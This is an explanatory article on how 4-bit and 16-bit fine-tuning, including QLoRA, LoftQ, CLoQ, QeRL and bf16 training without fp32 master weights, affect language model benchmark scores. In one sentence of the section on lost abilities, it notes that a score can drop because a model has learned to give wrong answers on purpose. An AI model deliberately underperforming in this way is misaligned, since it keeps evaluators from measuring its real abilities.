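# How 4-bit fine-tuning and low-precision weight updates affect the stability of language model capabilities

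## What do 4-bit and 16-bit training mean, and where does rounding enter?

Low-precision fine-tuning means training an existing language model further with some of its numbers stored in 16 bits or fewer instead of the traditional 32. This saves memory but introduces rounding, because a format with fewer bits has fewer possible values and the software rounds each number to a nearby value that the format allows. This rounding is called quantization, and the difference between the old and new values is the quantization error. Low-precision fine-tuning covers several practices. Some developers keep most of the model in 4 bits, leave that part unchanged, and train a small add-on. Others train the whole model and round every changed weight to 16 bits. Still others train at high precision and compress the finished model afterwards, which is called post-training quantization. The rounding happens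 at different points in these practices, so evidence that one of them disturbs a model's abilities does not carry over to the others.

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers called weights. During training, software runs text through the model, measures the error of its predictions as a single number called the loss, and calculates each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer then moves each weight a small step in the direction opposite its gradient. In the simplest version, the new weight is *w* − *ηg*, where *w* is the current weight, *g* is its gradient, and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step.

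Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that has already had general training, usually with much less data and a narrower aim, such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. Researchers track how an ability changes during a run by testing successive checkpoints.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that doing this in ordinary 16-bit training needs more than 780 gigabytes of memory for a model with 65 billion weights, or about 12 bytes per weight. The 16-bit weight itself takes up only two of those bytes. Most of the rest hold gradients and the running averages that Adam, a common optimizer, keeps for each weight.

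### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that picks out a power of two, and a fraction (or mantissa) that locates the number between that power of two and the next. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps. Of the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bf16 has 8 and 7 (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). The largest fp16 number is about 66,000, and small gradients can fall to zero, so trainers who use fp16 multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide it out afterwards. They can skip this with bf16 because its range matches that of 32-bit numbers, and bf16 became the usual choice for training large models.

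In a floating-point format, the step between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. The next bf16 value after 1 is about 1.0078. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 (0.015625) and 1/32 (0.03125), and bf16's seven fraction bits divide that interval into 128 equal steps of about 0.00012. The nearest bf16 value to 0.02 is about 0.02002. An update much smaller than the step can disappear when the software rounds the updated weight.

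| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.000000002 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.000015 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 0.00012 |
| NF4, block maximum 0.08 | none | none | about 0.007 |

### Four-bit blocks and NF4

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, too few for a useful exponent and fraction at the scale of a whole matrix. The usual remedy is to cut the matrix into small blocks and give each block its own scale. Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt (2025), in *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)*, write the procedure as

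*Q*(*w*) = *m* · *q*(*w*/*m*),

where *m* is the largest absolute value in the block and *q* rounds to the nearest of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1. The software stores a 4-bit code for each weight and one copy of *m* for the block. To recover a weight, it looks up the level and multiplies by *m*.

NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, is a set of levels that Dettmers and colleagues designed for storing weights in 4 bits. They based the levels on the quantiles of a normal distribution, because trained weights cluster around zero in roughly that shape. In a statistical test on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, 7.5% of neurons departed from normality at a threshold where chance alone would give 5%. The levels are closer together near zero than at the ends. From zero upward, they are 0, 0.0796, 0.1609, 0.2461, 0.3379, 0.4407, 0.5626, 0.7230 and 1. The standard block holds 64 weights.

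For example, if a block's largest magnitude is 0.08, dividing a weight of 0.02 by 0.08 gives 0.25. The nearest NF4 level is 0.2461, so the weight becomes 0.2461 × 0.08, or about 0.0197. The neighboring levels correspond to 0.0129 and 0.0270, so the local NF4 step is about 0.007, between 55 and 60 times the bf16 step at 0.02. Every original weight in this block from about 0.0163 to 0.0234 becomes 0.0197.

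The error in the example, 0.0003, happens to be small. The negative levels do not mirror the positive ones, so a weight of −0.02 in the same block would become −0.0228, an error nine times as large. The block's maximum matters even more. If one unusually large weight raised it from 0.08 to 0.8, then 0.02 would become 0.025 after division and round to zero. Blumenberg and colleagues therefore propose storing such outliers separately in bf16, which lowered both the rounding error and the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of the three main models they tested.

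Dettmers and colleagues described NF4 as information-theoretically optimal for normally distributed weights, reasoning that it uses all 16 levels equally often. Yoshida (2023) showed in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)* that it does not use them equally. A larger block tends to have a larger maximum, so dividing by that maximum pushes the other weights closer to zero, and the best levels therefore depend on the block size. Yoshida also found that codes that do use their levels equally perform worse than NF4 in language models. Blumenberg and colleagues add that equal use is the wrong criterion, and their own levels give a lower average error than NF4. The practical difference is modest at a block size of 64, but "4-bit" alone still doesn't fully describe an experiment. The widely used bitsandbytes library offers both NF4 and a plain 4-bit float, FP4, and its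 4-bit layer defaults to FP4, according to Hugging Face's *4-bit quantization* page. Dettmers and colleagues measured clearly better performance with NF4 than with FP4.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the memory cost of full fine-tuning by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who introduced the method, add a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix *W*, so that the layer computes

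*h* = *Wx* + (*α*/*r*)*BAx*.

Here *x* is the layer's input, and the thin matrices *A* and *B* make up the LoRA adapter. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is much smaller than *d* or *k*. The constant *α* sets the strength of the correction. People often shorten the adapted matrix to *W* + *BA*. Training starts with random values in *A* and zeros in *B*, so at the first step *BA* is zero and the model behaves exactly like its base.

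For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix *W*, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000 trainable numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in *W*. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adapting only two of the attention matrices in each layer shrank the checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as now the standard approach to fine-tuning large models.

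With the adapter so small, the frozen base takes up most of the remaining space. QLoRA stores that base in NF4. For each layer, the software

1. looks up the NF4 levels, multiplies them by their block maxima and so expands the base weights to bf16;
2. multiplies the layer's input by the expanded matrix in 16-bit arithmetic;
3. multiplies the same input by the adapter matrices and adds the result;
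4. on the way back, passes gradients through the expanded base but updates only the adapter.

QLoRA keeps the base weights stored in 4 bits throughout training but calculates in 16 bits, and no optimizer step has to be rounded to the coarse NF4 grid. Dettmers and colleagues used it to fine-tune the model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor, in less than 48 gigabytes of memory. They placed adapters on every linear layer because the usual practice at the time, placing them on only the query and value matrices, did not match full fine-tuning. They used learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002 for QLoRA and searched between 0.000001 and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning.

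QLoRA also rounds the block maxima, a step called double quantization. Storing a 32-bit maximum for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and storing the maxima in 8 bits reduces this to about 0.127 bits. In the running example, double quantization would slightly change the 0.08 and therefore the 0.0197, but the figures here don't include this change.

### Four places where rounding enters

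QLoRA rounds the **frozen base weights** once, before the first training step. A weight of 0.02 that is rounded to 0.0197 stays at 0.0197 throughout training. This rounding error can weaken a capability from the start and change what the adapter learns. It can't by itself explain a sudden drop halfway through a run, because the error doesn't change during training.

Training rounds the stored trainable weights at every update. These are the model's own weights in full fine-tuning and the entries of *A* and *B* in LoRA. Many training programs keep them in fp32 as master weights, which lets small updates accumulate, and use 16 bits only for the arithmetic.

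Whether a QLoRA run does this depends on the software. The original method keeps the adapter in bf16. Since version 0.12.0, the adapter library PEFT has by default promoted 16-bit adapter weights to fp32 "where appropriate", according to Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* page. qgallouedec (2025), a maintainer of Hugging Face's training library TRL, found in *Clean up model preparation* that a setting meant to force adapters into bf16 on a quantized base did not seem to work, and moved the logic into the trainers' start-up code. From version 0.26.0, several TRL trainers convert all trainable weights to bf16 whenever the base is quantized. danielhanchen (2026), in *Fix dtype mismatch in fp16 + 4-bit/8-bit LoRA training*, called this wrong because it overrides the user's choice of format, and disabled it in Unsloth, another fine-tuning library. Two QLoRA runs with the same data and learning rate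 can therefore store their adapters on grids whose spacing differs by a factor of 65,536.

The arithmetic format is a separate setting. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it defaults to fp32 for 4-bit models, and users who want bf16 have to request it.

Programs that keep fp32 master weights commonly use a rounded 16-bit copy, called the served copy, to produce the model's outputs. Benchmarks measure this copy. If a master weight rises from 0.02000 to 0.02005, its bf16 copy stays at 0.02002. The copy moves to 0.02014 only once the master weight passes 0.02008.

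The same weights can give different outputs in different software. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, often uses one program to generate the answers and another to compute the gradients. Qi and colleagues found that small differences in bf16 rounding between the two programs accumulate over a long answer until they assign it noticeably different probabilities, and that fp16 greatly reduces this mismatch. Average scores are less sensitive to rounding. Qi and colleagues also ran a small reasoning model in bf16, fp16 and fp32 on two sets of competition mathematics problems, each at two length limits. The scores for the three formats stayed within about 2.5 points of one another, and no format was consistently ahead.

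**The saved or deployed model.** Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* explains that saving a model after LoRA training normally stores only the adapter. Whoever loads the adapter later has to supply a base model, which may have a different precision from the one used in training. Suppose the adapter has learned to add 0.001 to the example weight. The result is 0.0207 on the NF4 base used in training and 0.0210 on the original 16-bit base. If a developer merges the adapter into the base and rounds the sum to NF4 again with the same block maximum, the result is 0.0197, and the adapter's contribution to that weight is lost. Whether a trained behavior survives such a conversion depends on many weights at once and has to be tested experimentally.

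### Lost abilities and abilities that do not show

A benchmark score is the share of test questions that a model answers acceptably under one set of conditions. It can fall because the weights no longer support the skill, but it can also fall while the skill is intact, for example because the model answers in a format that the grader rejects, refuses the question, or has learned to give wrong answers on purpose. Rounding could in principle lower the score either by damaging the calculation behind an answer or by changing a close choice between starting to answer and refusing, and the score alone would not show which had happened.

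*QLoRA* found that a model with a strong score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was not necessarily a strong chatbot, and vice versa. Training on about 9,000 examples of human-written conversation produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, but training on FLAN v2 produced higher MMLU scores.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a second measurement, such as testing with different prompts, using a more lenient grader, or training the model briefly to see how quickly the score returns. With LoRA, researchers can also switch the adapter off. The base weights never change, so this restores the starting model exactly, provided the base is loaded at the same precision. If the score recovers, the adapter caused the drop, but the adapted model might still be able to answer correctly under a different prompt.

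## How does a 4-bit base model change fine-tuning?

Ordinary LoRA starts from the original model, while QLoRA starts from a copy rounded to 4 bits, whose outputs already differ slightly. QLoRA's final scores are usually close to those of 16-bit LoRA, although several teams have measured gaps of about two to five points. Scores during training are much less well documented.

### The shifted starting point

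Call the matrix of quantization errors *E*, so that *Q*(*W*) = *W* + *E*. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoftQ*, pointed out that the standard LoRA initialization, which reproduces the original model on a 16-bit base, fails to do so on a quantized one:

1. Because *BA* starts at zero, each layer's first output comes from the base alone.
2. On a 4-bit base, that output is *Q*(*W*)*x* = *Wx* + *Ex*, so it is off by *Ex*.
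3. The next layer receives this altered output as its input and adds an error of its own.

The model thus begins with the full quantization error in every layer.

Storing a model in 4 bits can lower its benchmark scores substantially. *QeRL* (2025), which presents a system for reinforcement learning on 4-bit models, reports how models scored on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, before that training. Storing the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, in the 4-bit format NF4 lowered its score from 76.3% to 70.5%, and the 3-billion-weight version fell from 61.2% to 57.5%.

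The shift also changes the gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, and let *s* stand for the scaling constant *α*/*r*. The two adapter matrices then have the gradients

for *B*: *s* · *g*(*Ax*)ᵀ

for *A*: *s* · (*B*ᵀ*g*)*x*ᵀ.

At the first step, the gradient for *A* is zero because *B* is zero, so only *B* changes. The error *E* affects the two gradients only through *x*, which has passed through the rounded layers below, and *g*, which has come back through the rounded layers above. Apart from 16-bit arithmetic error, QLoRA therefore computes the correct gradient of a slightly different model.

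A small quantization error *E* changes the gradient with respect to the full weights by roughly *HE*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, of the loss. The 16-bit and 4-bit runs therefore take almost the same first step if the loss is nearly flat in the direction of the error, but step in different directions if it curves sharply. Random noise in the gradients tends to average out over many steps, but *E* is the same at every step, so its influence can accumulate.

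### What a low-rank adapter can correct

The adapter can undo the rounding completely only if its contribution equals −*E*, which is almost never possible because its rank is too low. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and *BA* has a rank of at most *r*, often 64 or less. Rounding errors vary almost independently from one weight to the next, so the error in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix usually has a rank close to 4,096.

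Singular value decomposition (SVD) shows how much of the rounding error a small adapter could remove. It splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, and the first *r* pieces form the best approximation of rank *r*. If the errors were independent, the largest 64 pieces of a 4,096-by-4,096 error matrix would account for only about 6% of the squared error. Real rounding errors have somewhat more structure, since blocks with a large maximum also have large errors, but a small adapter would still leave most of the error in place.

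A LoRA run and a QLoRA run of the same rank *r* can therefore reach identical weights only if *E* has rank 2*r* or less. In practice, their final weights differ even when their scores match.

An adapter can still restore most of a lost ability, because the loss depends on the model's outputs, and many different weights give similar outputs on the text the model processes in practice. Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization*. They rounded two of the three large matrices in each feed-forward block to 2 bits, attached adapters to them, and trained the adapters to match the original model's next-token probabilities on 10,000 synthetic text samples. This recovered 80–95% of the lost accuracy on nine of twelve benchmarks.

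In ordinary fine-tuning, the adapter's repairs to rounding damage lower the training loss only if the damage affects the training examples. A QLoRA run on mathematics could therefore restore the model's arithmetic and leave an unrelated skill slightly impaired.

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Quantized Large Language Models*, argue that a standard adapter lacks the capacity to learn the task and correct rounding errors at the same time. In their comparison, QLoRA's training loss stayed high and fluctuated, while 16-bit LoRA's fell much lower. They averaged neighboring inputs to the adapter and raised its rank, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. On LLaMA-7B, this raised the 4-bit model's MMLU score from 38.4% to 41.4%, while 16-bit LoRA scored 41.3% with or without the change. The rounded base model could evidently support a score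 of 41%, which the standard adapter did not reach.

### LoftQ and CLoQ

Another remedy is to start the adapter at a value that already cancels part of the error. LoftQ looks for a 4-bit matrix *Q* and an adapter product *BA* that together come as close as possible to the original weights. In symbols, it minimizes

‖*W* − *Q* − *BA*‖,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It alternates between two operations:

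1. Quantize *W* to get *Q*. In the first round this is the same base that QLoRA uses.
2. Compute the remainder *W* − *Q* and set *BA* to its best rank-*r* approximation, using SVD.
3. Quantize *W* − *BA* to get a new *Q*, and return to step 2.

Li and colleagues found that even one round helps and that the benefit levels off after a few. Five rounds on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix took 21 seconds on a server processor, and the result can be reused for any later task.

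LoftQ complicates the test of switching off the adapter, because doing so no longer restores the model that training started from. Switching it off also removes the adapter's initial correction for quantization error, leaving a base that was never used alone.

LoftQ's advantage over QLoRA is greatest below 4 bits. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3-base, a small model for language-understanding tasks, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 2-bit weights, QLoRA reached 79.9% and LoftQ 88.0%, against 90.5% for full fine-tuning. On Llama 2 with 2-bit weights, QLoRA failed to converge, whereas LoftQ reached 20.9% on GSM8K with the 7-billion-weight model. A large enough starting error can thus prevent training from converging, even though the error stays fixed during training.

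At 4 bits the results are mixed. On the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, LoftQ lowered perplexity from 5.70 to 5.24, close to the 5.08 of 16-bit LoRA, but the GSM8K score was almost unchanged, going from 35.1% to 35.0%. On the 13-billion-weight model, LoftQ raised the GSM8K score from 39.9% to 45.0%, above the 43.1% of 16-bit LoRA. The 16-bit score rose to 45.3% when Li and colleagues added weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting. They suggest that rounding may limit overfitting too.

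LoftQ weights every entry of the error equally. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights the error by its effect on the layer's output. Suppose the error has a component of size 3 in a direction where inputs typically measure 0.1, and a component of size 1 in a direction where they typically measure 2. These components produce output errors of 0.3 and 2. An adapter that can correct only one component would remove the first under LoftQ's criterion, leaving an output error of 2, and the second under CLoQ's, leaving an output error of 0.3.

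To estimate these effects, CLoQ runs 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through the original model and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix *X*. It chooses *Q* first, with an existing quantization method that also uses *X*. It then minimizes ‖(*Q* + *BA* − *W*)*X*‖ over the adapter. Deng and colleagues proved that this problem has an exact solution, which in the notation used here is

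*BA* = [(*W* − *Q*)*S*]ᵣ *S*⁻¹.

Here *S* is a matrix satisfying *SS*ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ, and [ ]ᵣ is the best rank-*r* approximation. Multiplying by *S* enlarges the error in directions where the inputs are large, the approximation keeps the largest components, and *S*⁻¹ undoes the scaling. The calculation needs two SVDs and no training.

The table gives the percentages that Deng and colleagues report for Llama 2. Each cell lists the 7-billion-weight model first and the 13-billion-weight model second.

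| Method | Base | GSM8K alone | Four arithmetic tests | Eight commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 16-bit | 36.9 / 45.3 | 53.7 / 58.7 | 84.6 / 87.3 |
| QLoRA | 4-bit | 35.1 / 39.9 | 53.7 / 59.5 | 82.5 / 84.8 |
| LoftQ | 4-bit | 35.0 / 45.0 | 52.3 / 58.3 | 83.9 / 86.5 |
| CLoQ | 4-bit | 40.6 / 49.3 | 54.6 / 59.5 | 84.2 / 87.0 |

QLoRA matched or slightly beat 16-bit LoRA on the four arithmetic tests and trailed it by 2.1 and 2.5 points on the commonsense tests. CLoQ closed most of the commonsense gap. Its lead over 16-bit LoRA on GSM8K alone should be treated with caution. The first three rows of that column match figures in *LoftQ* to the decimal, so the comparison is probably between runs that different teams tuned separately. With 3-bit weights, the 7-billion-weight model's arithmetic average fell to 1.7% under QLoRA but stayed at 53.6% under CLoQ.

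The outcome of fine-tuning depends on how the initial correction is split between *A* and *B*, as well as on the starting weights. Many pairs of *A* and *B* have the same product, and Deng and colleagues tried three of them on a 2-bit Llama 2, so all three runs began as the same model. The run that put the scale of the correction into *A* reached 33.7% on GSM8K, the run that divided it evenly reached 12.9%, and the run that put it into *B* reached 1.6%. The split can affect training this much because the gradient for each matrix contains the other matrix, so the split determines how fast each one moves. Das and colleagues likewise found that standard LoRA initialization trained more stably on their 2-bit weights than an SVD-based alternative.

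### Reinforcement learning on a 4-bit base

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers, and errors in its predictions usually only do harm. *QeRL* argues that the same errors can help in reinforcement learning.

The argument depends on how the training method obtains its signal. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Each answer then receives an advantage,

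(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Variety among the answers is therefore valuable.

Entropy measures that variety. For one token it is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all possible next tokens, and it is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Suppose a solution depends on one choice, and the model takes the usual option 99% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts takes the alternative is only about 8%. If the usual option's probability drops to 90%, that chance rises to 57%. *QeRL* reports that 4-bit models had higher entropy than the 16-bit model during training, especially in the early steps, and attributes this to quantization errors that flatten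 the output probabilities.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit floating-point formats with hardware support. NVFP4 uses smaller blocks and more precise scales than MXFP4. The GSM8K results before and after GRPO training with LoRA are below.

| Model | Base format | Untrained | After LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | bf16 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 14.9 |
| 3B | NF4 | 57.5 | 76.1 | 18.6 |
| 3B | MXFP4 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 13.6 |
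| 3B | NVFP4 | 59.4 | 83.3 | 23.9 |
| 7B | bf16 | 76.3 | 88.1 | 11.8 |
| 7B | NF4 | 70.5 | 85.0 | 14.5 |
| 7B | MXFP4 | 71.3 | 86.4 | 15.1 |
| 7B | NVFP4 | 73.4 | 88.5 | 15.1 |

NVFP4 beat bf16 clearly at 3B but by only 0.4 points at 7B. NF4 tied with bf16 at 3B and finished 3.1 points behind at 7B. The NF4 and MXFP4 scores in *QeRL* therefore contradict its statement that 4-bit models consistently outperform 16-bit ones.

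NF4's larger gains are weak evidence of better exploration, since part of each gain may come from repairing the rounding damage. The 7B results also fit poorly with the idea that more noise helps, because all three 4-bit formats gained about 15 points and kept their original ranking, with the least damaged format scoring highest.

The training conditions also differed. The 4-bit runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, and the bf16 LoRA runs used half that because bf16 LoRA collapsed late in training at higher rates. The researchers fitted the NVFP4 and MXFP4 weights to sample reasoning text but used default settings for NF4. In a separate comparison on the 7B model at the lower learning rate, the complete QeRL system did only slightly better than 16-bit LoRA. At 0.00003, 16-bit training often collapsed, while QeRL remained stable and learned faster.

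QeRL also adds fresh random noise to the model during training, because rounding error is fixed and exploration usually works best when it is strong at first and then fades. The standard deviation of this noise shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0005 over training. Adding it raised the NVFP4 scores to 83.7% at 3B and 90.8% at 7B, close to the 84.4% and 91.2% of full 16-bit fine-tuning. The results do not include a bf16 model with the same added noise, which would show whether 4-bit rounding contributes anything that ordinary noise would not.

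### The case that 4-bit training is harmless

The evidence that 4-bit and 16-bit training reach equal final performance goes back to the introduction of QLoRA, when Dettmers and colleagues compared the two on three kinds of model. On Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of written tasks, a T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 54.3 after full 16-bit fine-tuning, 55.4 with 16-bit LoRA and 55.3 with NF4 QLoRA. They also trained LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights on two instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU, where bf16 and NF4 both averaged about 53%. NF4 scored higher in four of the eight pairs of runs, lower in three and the same in one, and no difference exceeded 1.4 points. They concluded that adapter training can fully recover the performance lost to quantization.

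Later work supports this on other tasks. Li and colleagues found that QLoRA with 4-bit weights scored within about half a point of full fine-tuning on four language-understanding tests. The average scores on arithmetic tasks in *CLoQ* also show no loss.

The most recent comparison extends the result to a larger model and to reinforcement learning. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 32-billion-weight model for 100 GRPO steps with LoRA, once on an NF4 base and once on a bf16 base:

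| Test | NF4 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics set of 1,000 questions | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024, most likely answer | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, with extended reasoning | 52.5 | 50.0 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. In an early run with a single random seed, bf16 scored 6.7 points higher than NF4 on AIME, a difference of two problems. Verma retracted that result after NF4 scored slightly higher with four seeds, and notes that the 95% interval for a 30-question test is about ±18 points.

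Verma's other experiments suggest that which weights are trained can matter far more than the precision of the base model. On a 14-billion-weight model, LoRA on an NF4 base left the score on AIME with extended reasoning almost unchanged, going from 45.8% before training to 46.7% after. Full fine-tuning in bf16 lowered the score to 22.2%, although that run was twice as long.

These results make it unlikely that a 4-bit base generally does severe harm to fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence about small differences. In Verma's 32B comparison, training raised the last AIME score by only 5.0 points with NF4 and 2.5 with bf16, which left little room for the two models to differ. The four seeds also appear to vary how the model samples its answers, since the untrained model has a four-seed average too. The lower spread that Verma reports for NF4 is therefore weak evidence that repeated NF4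 training runs would give similar results.

A claim that QLoRA matches 16-bit LoRA depends just as much on how well the researchers tuned the 16-bit run. Dettmers et al. and Shen et al. both fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, and tested it on MMLU. Their QLoRA scores nearly agree, at 39.0% and 38.4% respectively, but their 16-bit LoRA scores were 38.4% and 41.3%. Dettmers et al. found parity and Shen et al. found a gap of about three points, mainly because the 16-bit run in Shen et al. did better.

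### What equal final scores leave open

During training in *QeRL*, the 3B bf16 model improved from 61.2% to 76.1%, while the 3B NF4 model started at 57.5% and reached the same score. The NF4 model therefore gained 3.7 points more, but its final score doesn't show whether it made up the difference in the first few steps, gradually, or in a jump.

The choice of baseline can create an apparent drop during training. If a researcher tests the original 7B model in bf16 and every checkpoint on its NF4 base, the score falls from 76.3% to 70.5% before the first update. A plot that omits the untrained NF4 model would make this drop look like damage from early training, followed by a recovery as the adapter learns.

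Precision may also change the speed of learning. On a harder mathematics dataset, the 7B model's reward rose quickly within about 200 steps under QeRL, but took more than 500 steps to rise similarly under 16-bit LoRA. A test at step 300 would have shown a large difference between the two runs that later shrank. The 4-bit run's higher learning rate could account for some or all of this difference.

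The evidence on stability is mixed. Shen and colleagues saw larger fluctuations with a 4-bit base in supervised fine-tuning, but *QeRL* found the 4-bit base more stable in reinforcement learning at high learning rates. As Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca, MMLU scores fell steadily under both QLoRA and full fine-tuning, so some declines are not caused by rounding.

Equal averages can also hide changes in individual abilities. Two models that each answer 77% of questions correctly may get different questions wrong. Models with equal mathematics scores may still differ in refusals, which some researchers have found to be weaker in quantized models.

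Only repeated testing during training can show what happens between the endpoints, and few of these comparisons include it. The training curves for QuAILoRA, another method of initializing the adapter, offer some evidence. For the 32B NF4 run, Verma gives one intermediate AIME score, 53.3% at step 50, followed by 52.5% at step 100. A temporary drop between steps 60 and 90 would not have affected either score.

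## What happens to weight updates too small for the number format?

QLoRA rounds its base model once and never updates it. When training does update weights and the software stores them in 16 bits, it has to round each one again after every optimizer step. If a step is much smaller than the gap between neighboring values, rounding returns the weight to its previous value. The next step starts from that same value and can be lost in the same way, so thousands of small steps in one direction may leave the weight unchanged.

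### The dead zone in bf16

Let *p* be the largest power of two that does not exceed |*w*|, the size of the weight. The seven fraction bits of bf16 divide the interval from *p* to 2*p* into 128 equal steps, so neighboring values are *p*/128 apart. Rounding to the nearest value therefore returns the old weight whenever

|update| < *p*/256.

This range of lost updates is the dead zone. Since *p* is between |*w*|/2 and |*w*|, the dead zone ends between |*w*|/512 and |*w*|/256. In bf16, updates smaller than about 0.2% of the weight are therefore always lost, and updates larger than about 0.4% always change it.

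For the example weight near 0.02, *p* is 1/64, the bf16 step is about 0.000122 and the half-step is about 0.000061. If the stored weight is 0.02002 and each optimizer step adds 0.000001, the first update covers less than 1% of the distance to the next bf16 value, so the result rounds back to 0.02002. After 1,000 such updates, the weight should have changed by 0.001, or about eight bf16 steps, but it is still 0.02002. The half-step in fp16 is one-eighth as large at this weight, about 0.0000076, but these updates are too small for it as well. On the NF4 grid from the earlier example, an update would have to exceed 0.003 to change the stored weight.

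Storing master weights in fp32 solves this problem, because an update of 0.000001 spans roughly 500 fp32 steps near 0.02. If a master weight starts at 0.02002 and increases by 0.000001 per update, it passes the rounding midpoint at 0.02008 after about 61 updates, and the bf16 copy then moves to 0.02014. The bf16 copy lags behind the master weight, but the small updates still accumulate.

Rounding also changes the size of some updates that it doesn't erase. Without master weights, an update of 0.00007 to the same weight rounds up to a full step of 0.00012.

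It is easy to train without master weights by accident. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) describes a common setup that loads the model in bf16 and then turns on the trainer's bf16 option. That option sets the precision of the arithmetic but doesn't create an fp32 copy of the weights, so the optimizer updates the bf16 weights directly. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) checked 12 open codebases for vision-language-action models, which extend language models to control robots. In nine, a default or documented recipe stored trainable weights in bf16 without an fp32 copy. Two guides for one library called this mixed precision, a term that normally implies master weights.

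### How many weights stop moving

The Adam optimizer makes the effect of the dead zone easy to predict. Ignoring a small constant, it changes each weight by

−*η* · *m*/√*v*,

where *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. If the gradient is steady, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about *η*, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, *m* is close to zero and the step is much smaller than *η*. The learning rate is thus a rough ceiling on the step. Comparing it with the dead zone shows that weights larger than 512*η* should never move, and that some weights between 256*η* and 512*η* should not move either.

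Shiromani tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Shiromani ran each method twice on identical data, once with fp32 master weights and once with bf16 weights alone. Each run lasted 600 steps at a constant learning rate. The table shows the share of weights that the bf16 run left exactly unchanged from start to end, and how far each run moved the weights as a whole, as a percentage of their overall size.

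| Training | Learning rate | Frozen in bf16 | Distance, bf16 | Distance, fp32 master | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.019% | 0.13% | 7 |
| SFT | 0.000005 | 90% | 0.39% | 0.60% | 1.5 |
| SFT | 0.00005 | 36% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.8 |
| DPO | 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.0023% | 0.032% | 14 |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 91% | 0.059% | 0.29% | 5 |
| DPO | 0.00005 | 37% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.8 |

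In runs with other seeds at the highest learning rate, up to 46% of the weights did not change. With master weights, nearly every weight changed. The example weight of 0.02 would not change at any of the three rates, because even the highest, 0.00005, is less than 0.000061, which is half the gap between representable numbers near 0.02.

The measured cutoff was also close to the predicted one. In a 40-step check at a learning rate of 0.000005, no weight larger than 0.003 changed, compared with a predicted limit of 0.0026. The measured limit was slightly higher because Adam's step can briefly exceed the learning rate, by a factor of about three according to Shiromani.

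Since only small weights could move, the bf16 runs also changed the model differently. Shiromani measured how strongly each set of weight changes altered the model's next-token probabilities, compared with random changes of the same size. At equal distance from the starting weights, the changes made without master weights had 1.8 to 7.3 times less effect than those made with them. Training a bf16 run for longer might therefore not reproduce the fp32 run. These measurements cover only weights and output probabilities, so they don't show how much benchmark scores would differ.

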